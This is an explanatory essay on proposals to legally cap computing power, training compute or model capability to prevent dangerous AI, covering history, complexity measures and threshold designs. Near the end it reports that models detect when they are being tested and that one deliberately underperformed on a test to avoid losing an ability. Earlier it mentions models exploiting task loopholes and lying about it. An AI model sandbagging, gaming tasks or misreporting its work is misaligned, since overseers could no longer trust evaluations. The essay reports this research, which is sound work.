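# Legal limits on powerful computers and complex software as a way to prevent dangerous AI

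## What the proposal is and the reasoning behind it

Legal limits on computing are one proposed way to prevent dangerous artificial intelligence (AI). A law could ban building computers or software above a set level of complexity, computing power or capability, or it could require a licence to build them, which an authority would grant on conditions. The law could apply to hardware, meaning chips and the data centres that house them, or to software, meaning AI models and the processes that produce them.

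Such limits could take very different legal forms. A government could ban the manufacture of faster chips. It could leave chips on sale but require anyone with a large number of them to register and admit inspectors. It could forbid companies to produce AI models above a certain size, or require them to get a regulator's approval first. Supporters are mostly concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at essentially all mental tasks. Some want to ban it by name, as a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would do (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026).

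The fullest current version of the proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty of November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training, locate and monitor the world's AI chips, and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty easier to evade.

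### How people make and run an AI model

As the physicist Anthony Aguirre explains early in *Keep the Future Human*, an ordinary program follows instructions that somebody wrote, while current AI systems learn their tasks from data or experience. In rough outline, engineers train a language model by starting with a network of numbers, called weights, set more or less at random. They give the network a stretch of text, and it predicts the next word. Software compares the prediction with the real word, works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have improved the prediction, and adjusts the weights accordingly. After trillions of predictions, the weights contain what the model has learned about subjects such as grammar, chemistry or programming. Developers then train the model further on conversations and on tasks whose answers they can check.

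This process is called training. It produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Scher and colleagues put the count at hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. Running the model to get answers or actions is called inference. During inference, the weights stay fixed, and the model takes in text and produces its reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

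Training and inference both consist of arithmetic, and the unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. A total of FLOP measures how much work a task took. FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures how fast a chip or computer works. The two relate as distance does to speed, and a law can limit either. For a model with N weights that trains on D tokens, a common rule of thumb is

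training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where training compute means the total FLOP spent producing the model. Each token costs about two operations per weight to make the guess and about four more to work out the corrections. (In models that use only some of their weights on each token, N counts only the ones in use.) Inference needs only the guess, so about 2 × N per token. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, while one token of its output takes 2 × 10^11, some thirty trillion times less.

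An AI chip is a processor built mainly for this sort of arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, the common unit for counting computing power, has a rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in a number format common in training, and a large training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model close to the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. That would take a single H100 more than three hundred years, and four thousand of them about a month. At the 2025 price given by the MIRI team, roughly $500,000 for sixteen, four thousand H100s would cost some $125 million, excluding buildings and electricity.

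A handful of people can write the code for a training run, but few organisations can buy and power the hardware. The main expense also comes before the dangerous model exists. Once a model is trained, copying its weights costs almost nothing, and a government that wanted to contain it would have to police inference as well. Scher and colleagues expect that to be more invasive, and they give this as a reason to act before training.

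### Where the idea came from

The modern debate owes much to Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In an essay for Wired (2000), Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, including intelligent machines, because their products might one day copy themselves. Joy thought defensive shields would come too late or be as dangerous as the threat, and so proposed "relinquishment", which meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". The precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. Enemies could duplicate these weapons with very little effort once a country had made the enormous effort to invent them.

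Joy recognized that the new technologies would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Uranium and plutonium need mining and refining, whereas ideas can be copied freely. Inspectors could also distinguish military from commercial nuclear work reasonably well and measure the radioactivity from bomb tests. The new technologies were entirely commercial, and verification gets harder the more the forbidden work resembles the permitted work. Joy expected inspection on an unprecedented scale, with a real loss of privacy, and hoped that scientists would adopt a code of conduct and report violators. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply that appeared within weeks, called the whole idea unrealistic.

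Joy's scheme lacked an equivalent of uranium, and the computer scientist Anthony Berglas proposed the computer chip. Berglas (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, reasoned that a computer about as good at programming as people are could improve a copy of itself, which could improve the next copy, at an accelerating rate. He also argued that the software need not be large. The human genome fits on a compact disc, and by his rough arithmetic the part of it that separates human intelligence from a chimpanzee's might come to 0.01 megabytes. A few clever insights might therefore be enough, and no law would stop a small team somewhere from having them. Fast chips, by contrast, need ultra-pure silicon, elaborate designs, precise machinery and a great deal of money, which puts making them beyond the reach of a small team. Berglas therefore proposed making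 it illegal to build faster chips, to "starve any Artificial Intelligence of computing power". Nuclear weapons were the model here too, since a bomb is fairly easy to make for anyone who already has the fuel, but the fuel is very hard to make.

Computers of the time already understood speech almost as well as people. Berglas estimated that this task takes well over 0.01 per cent of the brain, so a machine ten thousand times faster than a desktop might match the whole brain. In that case, freezing computer power at existing levels would come too late. Berglas argued that governments should ideally destroy existing processors and return to something like the desktop computer of 1990, which had a 10-megahertz processor and one megabyte of memory and ran word processors and spreadsheets perfectly well. Berglas claimed only that this would delay dangerous AI, perhaps by a few decades or centuries,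 during which research on friendly AI could continue.

Berglas believed that AI was held back by missing software and seldom by slow hardware. But the code that trains a modern model is fairly short, and it achieves little without vast amounts of data and computation. The case for controlling chips is therefore stronger now than his 2008 reasoning suggested. Berglas himself later stopped believing that anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent advanced AI.

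*Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen (2012), took up Berglas's suggestion and asked how easily a government could stop the long-running fall in the price of computing power (Moore's law). Fewer than fourteen companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing. Twenty could make chips with features 130 nanometres wide, an old standard, and only five could manage 22. A chip factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010. Such factories are also easily disrupted. In December 2010, a voltage dip lasting less than a tenth of a second at one Toshiba factory cut world production of flash memory for the quarter by 7.5 per cent. Branwen concluded that terrorists could not do lasting damage to the industry but that a coalition of states could regulate it, and that hiding a competitive factory would be difficult.

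Branwen claimed only that slowing hardware progress was feasible. He did not argue for doing it, and he warned that slower growth kills people because poverty does. He was thinking mainly of brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a human brain, for which estimates of the required speed ran from 10^18 to 10^43 FLOP/s. Slower hardware would delay emulation, but if well-designed AI built from scratch turned out to need less computing, the delay could make that AI more likely to arrive first. The essay is therefore less reassuring than its title suggests for people who mainly fear AI designed from scratch.

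Branwen argued that societies can give up a technology, citing Ming China, which ended its great sea voyages, and Tokugawa Japan, which suppressed firearms. Neither renunciation lasted, since China now has a navy and Japan fought in the Second World War. By 2015, researchers who catalogued responses to AI risk had listed the idea under two entries, "Outlaw AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a machine with human-level ability across the board) and "Restrict hardware", and had judged such proposals not viable. They knew of no general, multi-use technology that anyone had given up for good, and they saw no theoretical reason to expect a first case. Countries that stopped using the pesticide DDT, or the CFCs that damage the ozone layer, had reasonable alternatives, and AI probably has none. The researchers still generally favoured regulation, because they thought an arms race between developers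 would be one of the worst possible outcomes.

The idea has since returned in a narrower form. Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, called for hard limits on the computation that anyone may use to train or run a neural network. These limits would affect the few very large jobs that need thousands of specialised chips, but not a 1990 desktop or a 2026 laptop, so they would restrict the public much less than Berglas's proposal. The approach depends on dangerous AI continuing to need jobs that large.

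### The argument in five premises

Put together, the reasoning has five premises, and the proposal needs all of them.

1. Some AI that people could build would be catastrophic, possibly to the point of human extinction.
2. Nobody can reliably make such AI safe before somebody builds it.
3. Building it requires something scarce and visible.
4. The law can control that thing.
5. The control costs less than the risk it removes.

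The argument for premise 1 is that a highly capable AI system whose goals did not include human survival could kill people, either deliberately, to keep them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Such a system might arrive quickly if AI takes over AI research and each generation speeds up the next. Scher and colleagues rely on expert opinion for the size of the risk. They report that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, supposing that AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

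The main reason for doubt is that these numbers are opinions about a kind of machine no one has observed, with no past cases to check them against. The same survey also implies that most respondents put the chance below 10 per cent. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier repeats his 2018 judgement that fear of AI reflects present-day society more than what is coming. He is more concerned about inequality and the power that AI gives to governments and corporations now. The 2018 judgement predates every model in current use, which limits its value as a forecast. The MIRI team replies to doubters that even 10 per cent is far too high, since nuclear regulators act on risks hundreds of times less likely. That is a good answer to someone who accepts 10 per cent as a rough estimate, but it does little to address the objection that the figure has no basis.

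Premise 2 follows more directly from how training works. A model's behaviour comes from its trained weights, not from instructions someone wrote, so developers cannot set its goals by hand or confidently predict what it will do in situations unlike its training. Scher and colleagues add that current methods fail at easier problems. Users can still prompt models into producing what their developers tried to prevent, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and sometimes lie about it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully defend the claim that alignment, giving AI the aims its makers intend, will come too late.

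The strongest reason for doubt here is that AI might do much of the safety research itself. OpenAI once had a team with that aim, which it later disbanded, and Anthropic has made it a key focus. Scher and colleagues grant that the plan might work if companies were much more cautious than they are today, but they object that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while systems strong enough to solve it may be too dangerous to rely on. The disagreement is about whether there will be a period when AI is good enough to help and still safe to use, and how long it would last. Today's failures show that current methods are unreliable, which is some evidence about the next few years but weak evidence about what a large automated research effort could achieve. Supporters of limits can make the more modest claim that nobody can yet be confident of success, which is hard to dispute.

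Legal drafting can't settle either question, but the answers affect how large the risk is, which a government must judge when it weighs the delay it would gain against the drawbacks. Someone who rejects both premises can still want some limits, because a halt would also slow mass unemployment and the misuse of AI by criminals or governments.

Lawmakers test the claim that dangerous AI needs something scarce and visible when they have to define what they are restricting, choose something they can measure, and set a numerical limit. Chips fit that description today, but they would fit it less well if better methods let a few machines achieve the same capability, or if a different approach to AI needed little computing.

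Most of the practical work in legally controlling the scarce resources needed for dangerous AI is writing the rule, tracking the hardware, and dealing with software and research, which can't be tracked like physical goods. Control also depends on other countries, so Aguirre's proposal in *Keep the Future Human* includes an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

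How the drawbacks compare depends on how much control turns out to be necessary. Those that Scher and colleagues list for their own plan include forgone benefits of AI, the loss of the American lead, losses to industry and financial markets, and some added risk of authoritarian rule. These are the drawbacks as long as the law only has to cover large collections of specialised chips. If progress in AI methods continued unchecked, they write, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

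## Why complexity itself is hard to write into a rule

A literal limit on complexity would require a legislature to choose a measure, set a maximum and punish anyone who exceeded it. Engineers and mathematicians already have several measures of complexity for software and chips. An official could check some of them in seconds, and one comes close to measuring what supporters of limits worry about. But each has a defect that would keep it from serving as the main test in a law against dangerous AI.

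### Lines and branches

The simplest measure of software is the number of lines of code, but even that needs a definition. In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, the blogger sk ran four counting programs on the same June 2026 version of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The counts ranged from 30.5 million lines, for one tool's count of code alone, to 43.2 million for every line in every file, including documentation. A statute could resolve this discrepancy by naming the tool to be used.

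A worse problem is that line counts can rank AI training programs as simple. *nanoGPT*, a training program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, consists mainly of two files of about 300 lines each. It reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in about four days on one machine with eight AI chips. The line count somewhat understates nanoGPT's complexity, because the program relies on large libraries that other people wrote. But Karpathy's later *microgpt* fits the whole procedure for training and running a small model into 200 lines of Python with no outside libraries. Karpathy wrote that everything else is "just efficiency."

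Efficiency matters in practice, and a company that trains on thousands of chips needs far more code to coordinate them. But a model's size is only a setting in the program, so someone can define a model a thousand times larger by changing a few numbers, without adding a line. Most of the code in Linux is drivers, which operate particular pieces of hardware. The driver for AMD's graphics chips alone has about 6.35 million lines. A limit that allowed Linux would almost certainly allow any training program too, while catching nanoGPT would require a limit so low that it outlawed most useful software.

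Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, counts the independent paths through a program. To calculate it, an engineer draws the program as a graph in which the nodes are blocks of instructions and the edges are the possible moves between them. The score is

cyclomatic complexity = E − N + 2

where E is the number of edges and N the number of nodes. Code that runs straight through scores 1. A single choice between two actions has four nodes (the test, the two actions and the point where they rejoin) and four edges, so it scores 2.

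NASA's *SWE-220* already requires every safety-critical software component to have a cyclomatic complexity of 15 or lower, unless a responsible manager reviews the excess and waives the limit in writing. The cap works well for its purpose of making testing feasible, since a component that scores 15 has 15 independent paths through its code and needs at least 15 test cases. But it does not limit what the whole program can do, because it applies to each component separately and NASA advises programmers to split any module that exceeds it.

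A rule that counts branches would also miss AI almost entirely. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that the most common neural networks consist only of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear functions, arranged in layers. Such code has few branches however large the network is, whereas the Linux kernel scores about 2.7 million by one tool's count, as sk reports. An AI model's complexity lies in its weights, which a branch counter treats as data.

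### Kolmogorov complexity and logical depth

One mathematical measure that does apply to data is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given file and then stops. A file of a billion zeros has very low complexity because a one-line program can print it. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, whatever the file, because a program written in one language can run programs written in another.

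The drawback for a regulator is that no program can compute the complexity of every file. Suppose a program K could. A second program could then go through all files from the shortest up, run K on each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeded a billion bits. This second program would be much shorter than a billion bits, since it needs only K, a loop and the number one billion. (If K were very long, a larger number would work.) But by definition, no program that short can print a file of that complexity, so K cannot exist.

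Compression software can still show that a file's complexity is at most a certain amount. A developer could therefore prove compliance with a cap by producing a short enough program, but a prosecutor generally could not prove a violation.

Random data also scores highest. There are 2^n files of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs more than ten bits shorter than that, so fewer than one file in a thousand can shrink by more than ten bits. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes more generally in *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* that "the overwhelming majority of strings are patternless." A disk full of recorded coin tosses would therefore score higher than any AI model whose file was appreciably smaller than the disk. The physicist Charles Bennett concluded in *Complexity in the Universe* that this kind of information is best understood as a measure of randomness.

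Bennett's alternative, logical depth, is the time a computer needs to produce an object from a program close to the shortest that can produce it. His first tentative version, which *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes, used only the shortest program. But a program a few bits longer might run enormously faster, so Bennett changed the definition to take slightly longer programs into account. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* (2012), he calls an object d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in less than time d could be shortened by at least s bits.

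A record of coin tosses is shallow on this measure, because the shortest program for it contains the results and prints them immediately. A row of zeros is shallow too. The second million digits of pi might be deep, because a short program can produce them, but only by a long calculation, as far as anyone knows. Model weights also look deep, because a developer could regenerate them from the training code, the data and the random starting values, but probably only by repeating most of the training.

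Logical depth therefore resembles a limit on computation spent, and it fits the idea behind the proposal better than the other measures of complexity do. Bennett imagines rerunning the history of the Earth with every chance event replaced by the output of a simple formula. Living things in that world would have very little Kolmogorov complexity, but about the same depth as real ones. Likewise, a system that learned a game entirely by playing against itself might be described in a few pages and still take a vast amount of computing to produce.

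As a legal test, depth fails in the opposite way to Kolmogorov complexity. Bennett notes that someone can prove a deep object deep, with exponential effort, but nobody can prove a shallow one shallow, so an honest developer could never demonstrate compliance. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) proves that for some sequences of files, one extra bit of slack reduces the depth by an amount that grows faster than any computable function. Real model files may behave better than these mathematical constructions, but no regulator could check whether they do. Counting arithmetic operations while a developer performs them is much easier, and is roughly what a limit on training compute requires.

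### Weights and transistors

The number of weights in a model is easy to count, and the developer chooses it before training begins. For several years it was also a fair guide to ability, because larger models were usually better.

The number of weights is only a loose guide to ability, however, since ability also depends on how much a model learns per weight. In 2022 DeepMind compared its 280-billion-weight model Gopher with a new model, Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion weights but trained on more than four times as much text. Both took roughly 5 or 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, by the rule of thumb 6 × N × D, but Chinchilla did better on most tests. Developers have since found other ways to get more from small models, such as using cleaner data, training on the output of larger models, and letting a model reason at length before it answers. A cap on weights would push developers towards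 all of these. They could also divide a system into several models that work together, each below the cap.

A limit on the number of weights can also cover too many systems. Some systems that choose advertisements and social media posts have more than a trillion weights, nearly all of them in lookup tables that record facts about users and items. People may object to these systems for reasons other than a fear that they might escape human control.

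The obvious hardware equivalent is the number of transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, has 80 billion. Apple's M2 Ultra, a 2023 chip for desktop computers used in work such as video editing, has 134 billion. A limit set between the two would ban the desktop chip and permit the AI chip, although the M2 Ultra's graphics processor reaches only about 3 per cent of the H100's rated speed. The H100 devotes much of its area to the multiplications that neural networks need, while the M2 Ultra divides its transistors among general-purpose processors, graphics, video and other functions.

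American export law nevertheless uses a transistor count in a more limited role. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) to stop Chinese buyers from ordering restricted AI chips through front companies. The restriction depends on a chip's performance, which a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs often can't verify. Its contract may forbid it to analyse the design, and the design file may not be enough to determine performance anyway. But the factory knows the chip's area and which manufacturing process it used, so it can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the area by the transistor density of that process.

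Under the rule, officials presume that any chip made with a sufficiently modern process is a restricted data-centre chip. A chip can overcome this presumption if the factory, or an approved packaging company, attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The ceiling rises in 2027 and 2029 for products without the fast memory that AI chips use. An earlier warning level of 50 billion had proved too high, because chips below it could still exceed the performance limit. A chip can also overcome the presumption if its designer is on the government's list of trusted companies. Apple is on the list, so its large desktop chips pass. Nvidia is on it too, but the H100 remains restricted because of its performance. The law firm Miller & Chevalier reported in mid-2026 that the rule was still in effect.

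The count works here because it is used only to determine who has to answer further questions. On its own, it would misclassify the M2 Ultra, and the list of trusted companies exists partly to correct such errors.

### Judging behaviour directly

No procedure can examine every possible program and always determine correctly whether it behaves dangerously, so a legislature that banned dangerous behavior instead of using these measures would have no test that is always correct for every possible program. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack.

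Melo and colleagues give an informal version of the argument. Suppose an inspector has a checker that correctly labels every program safe or dangerous. Someone then writes a program that runs a copy of the checker on the program's own code. The program does something dangerous if the answer is "safe" and something harmless if the answer is "dangerous". The checker is wrong in both cases, so no perfect checker can exist.

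The theorem applies only to a program's behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, points out that structural properties, such as whether a program's description has at most 100 states, remain decidable. This helps explain the appeal of limits on size, which an inspector can always determine, even though the concern is how a program behaves.

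Real computers have finite memory, so an inspector could in principle test every possible input, but there are far too many to test in practice. Melo and colleagues accept that exhaustive testing is possible in theory for a network with a fixed input of L bits, which has 2^L possible inputs. Forty characters of text allow about 10^96 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

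Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for every program, so an inspector may still be able to judge a particular one. Antivirus software catches a great deal of malicious code, although no scanner could catch all of it. Regulators can also put the burden of proof on the builder by refusing permission until they receive a proof of safety. They would then not have to decide every case, because a computer can check a finished proof mechanically even where no general method exists for finding one. Melo and colleagues favour a similar approach, in which developers would start with components they had proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof.

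Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control advanced AI, concedes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that developers can design a particular system rather than accept an arbitrary one. But he argues that most AI researchers pay little attention to safety, so in practice the world will get the arbitrary kind. This argument rests on researchers' incentives, which a licensing law would change. It therefore counts more against relying on voluntary restraint than against requiring proof.

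The more serious objections are to requiring builders to prove that their systems are safe. A proof needs an exact statement of what counts as safe. Melo and colleagues give the easy example of a program that must output a probability, where a simple function can force every answer to be between 0 and 1. Nobody has an equivalent function for "does not help anyone to commit mass murder", and the same answer about chemistry may be harmless when given to one user and dangerous when given to another. Gumbau Mezquita adds that some safe systems cannot be proved safe within the chosen formal framework, so regulators would reject some of them. He also shows that no general procedure can determine whether a safety property will still hold after a system next modifies itself. A cautious regulator would therefore ask for a new proof after every change.

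A universal requirement of this kind would be impractical for ordinary software. The proof of seL4, one of the best-known verified programs, took about twenty person-years, including work on the tools, for an operating system kernel with just under 9,000 lines of C. At the same rate per line, a proof of Linux would take some 70,000 person-years, and its developers added more than half a million lines between version 7.1 and the first test release of 7.2. Urgent security fixes would have to wait until their proofs were finished. Automated proof-writing could greatly reduce the labour, but somebody would still have to specify what each program must never do. The requirement is tolerable only if it applies to a small class of systems, and regulators would need a measure to identify that class.

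### What a usable measure must do

If the law limits software by a measure of complexity, systems below the limit should be much less dangerous than systems above it, and should remain so as methods improve. The number of weights in a model was a fairly good measure for a time, then became less reliable. The measure doesn't have to match danger exactly if the limit leaves a margin and somebody has the authority to revise it.

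Officials must also be able to check the measure in advance. Tests of a finished model's abilities track danger more directly than any count of its parts, but no one can run them until the weights exist and can be stolen. A developer can give the number of weights from its plans before training, and a factory can estimate a chip's transistors before shipping it.

Finally, the measure has to exclude harmless software and hardware, including operating systems, desktop computers and disks full of random numbers. This matters for enforcement as well as fairness, since inspectors who must examine millions of ordinary programs will have little time for the few that could be dangerous. The American chip rule suggests that one number need not meet all three requirements, because regulators can use a crude count to select cases and then decide them by closer examination. Most current proposals use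 training compute to select the cases.

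## Choosing a measurable substitute for complexity

Training compute is the leading candidate to substitute for complexity. Lawmakers could instead limit the size of the computer, the model's results on capability tests, its loss (a score for how well it predicts text) or the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. None of the five is a reliable sign of danger that officials can check in advance and that also leaves harmless systems unrestricted.

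### Training compute

Officials can estimate training compute (C) in advance with the formula C = 6 × N × D, because a developer chooses the number of weights (N) and training tokens (D) before training starts. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model released in 2024 with 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

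An inspector can compare this figure with hardware records. Meta reported about 31 million hours of H100 time for the model, enough for 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP at full rated speed. The chips therefore ran at about a third of their rated speed, which is ordinary for a large training run. If a developer's figure implied a much lower speed, the inspector would have reason to ask what else the chips had been doing. Outsiders without such records can make large errors. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they had overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's 2026 models.

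Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute is currently the best measure for deciding which general-purpose models deserve scrutiny. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Developers can estimate their compute use before training begins, and an outside party, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, can check it. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler argued that crossing the threshold should only trigger notification, testing and a risk assessment, and that regulators should base any further requirements on the results.

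Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, was much more critical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so thresholds like those governments had adopted were likely to fail. Small models kept outperforming much larger ones, as when Meta's Llama 3 8B beat Falcon 180B, a model from the year before with more than twenty times as many weights. By the formula, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Falcon 180B about 4 × 10^24. Hooker recommended thresholds that change as the field does, and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk.

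The two positions are closer than they sound, since neither would let compute alone decide what happens to a model. In Hooker's examples, small models caught up with older large ones but did not reach a new ability first. If dangerous abilities first appear in the models that use the most compute, a threshold would identify those models in time, and regulators would have a while to lower it before algorithmic progress brought the same abilities to smaller models. Such a threshold is good enough for triggering an inspection but much less adequate for a ban on superintelligence, because a single missed model could cause the disaster the law is meant to prevent.

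The formula also covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. If a model with 100 billion weights writes 10 trillion tokens of attempts, the writing alone takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, at 2 × N per token. That is a third of the compute needed to pretrain the same model on the same number of tokens.

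A statute can require developers to count reinforcement learning compute toward the training total, but it can't easily allow for the possibility that a FLOP of reinforcement learning adds more ability than a FLOP of pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many tests into one scale, began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing suggests that reinforcement learning may have contributed, though other things changed in those years too.

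Distillation, in which a small model trains on the output of a large one, creates a similar gap. In 2025 DeepSeek trained several small open models on about 800,000 examples that came largely from its big model R1. One of them, with 32 billion weights, scored higher than OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and programming tests. The extra training took very little compute, because the compute-intensive learning had already happened in R1. A law could count the large model's compute towards the small model's total, but officials would have to trace the source of the small model's training data.

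Finally, a model's training compute is fixed once training ends, so a limit on it doesn't stop users from getting more out of the model later by letting it reason for longer or by running thousands of copies together.

### The size of the computer

A law could instead limit the hardware, measured by the number of AI chips in one place, their combined speed in FLOP/s, or an indirect sign of either, such as electrical power. An inspector can count chips before anyone runs a program on them. The limit also applies to reinforcement learning, distillation and inference without separate rules for each, because they all use the same chips.

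The total amount of work a computer does depends on how long it runs as well as how fast it is. A job that takes four thousand H100s a month takes one thousand of them about four months. A developer can also divide a training run between several data centres, although sending data between them slows the training.

The more serious defect is that size is a poor guide to use. Chips that could train a dangerous model could also be used to answer millions of customers' questions or search for new drugs, so a simple ban above a certain size would stop a great deal of harmless work. Size is better suited to deciding who must register and let inspectors check what the chips are used for.

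### Tests of capability

Tests come closest to measuring what lawmakers care about. Some AI companies already use them as triggers in their safety policies. They name a capability that would be intolerable without extra safeguards, then test for it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, gives the example of helping people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Assessors might ask novices to work through a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often they succeed. A legislature could require a licence for any model that raised the success rate by more than a set amount.

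A rule based on tested abilities would not restrict weather forecasting or advertising systems, however much computing they used. It would also apply to a small model that had become dangerous through distillation or better methods. Its main drawback is that assessors need a working system to test. Developers can test unfinished versions during training, and results from one model give some warning about the next. This helps if abilities grow gradually, but if they jump, the weights of a dangerous model could exist before anyone had seen a worrying score.

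A low score is also hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the assessors may have given it poor instructions and tools. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, companies justify releasing models partly by pointing to upper bounds on their risk, and tests that could establish such a bound are running out. Once a model does well on every available test, assessors know only that its ability exceeds what the tests can measure.

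Models can also often detect that they are being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues asked leading models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025). The best models did far better than chance, though not as well as people. This does not show that models change their behaviour when they recognise a test, but assessors can no longer assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere.

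A model may even do badly on purpose. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave models an arithmetic test along with documents warning that their arithmetic ability would be removed if they scored highly. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got far fewer answers right than when it had a reason to do well. The result shows that a low score can conceal an ability, but not how often models hold back in ordinary tests, because the setting was artificial and the documents spelled out the consequence.

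A high score on a test of dangerous abilities is therefore much better evidence than a low one. A law can reasonably restrict a model because it scored high, but exempting a model with very high training compute because it scored low would be much riskier.

### Pretraining loss

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down together. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) pointed out that this left open what they should measure. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an answer. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argued that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that most other techniques only harness the result. On this view, companies should track how good the predictor is.

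Developers measure this on text that the model has not seen in training. At each position they record p, the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Over T tokens,

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4 and a loss of about 1.39. Better predictions mean a lower loss.

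Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures, which are usually secret. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4 on a fixed set of OpenAI's internal code. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data on OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

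Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard. Loss has a clear advantage over training compute. If a company finds a way to train equally good models with half the compute, it can train better models under a compute limit but not under a loss limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who prefers loss to compute alone for this reason.

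Developers can also predict loss fairly well before training. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. During training, developers can monitor the loss and stop when it reaches the limit.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. A Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), summarises them. Loss leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can change the number by altering how they set up training or format the evaluation. A limit based on loss would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous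 way to make a model capable.

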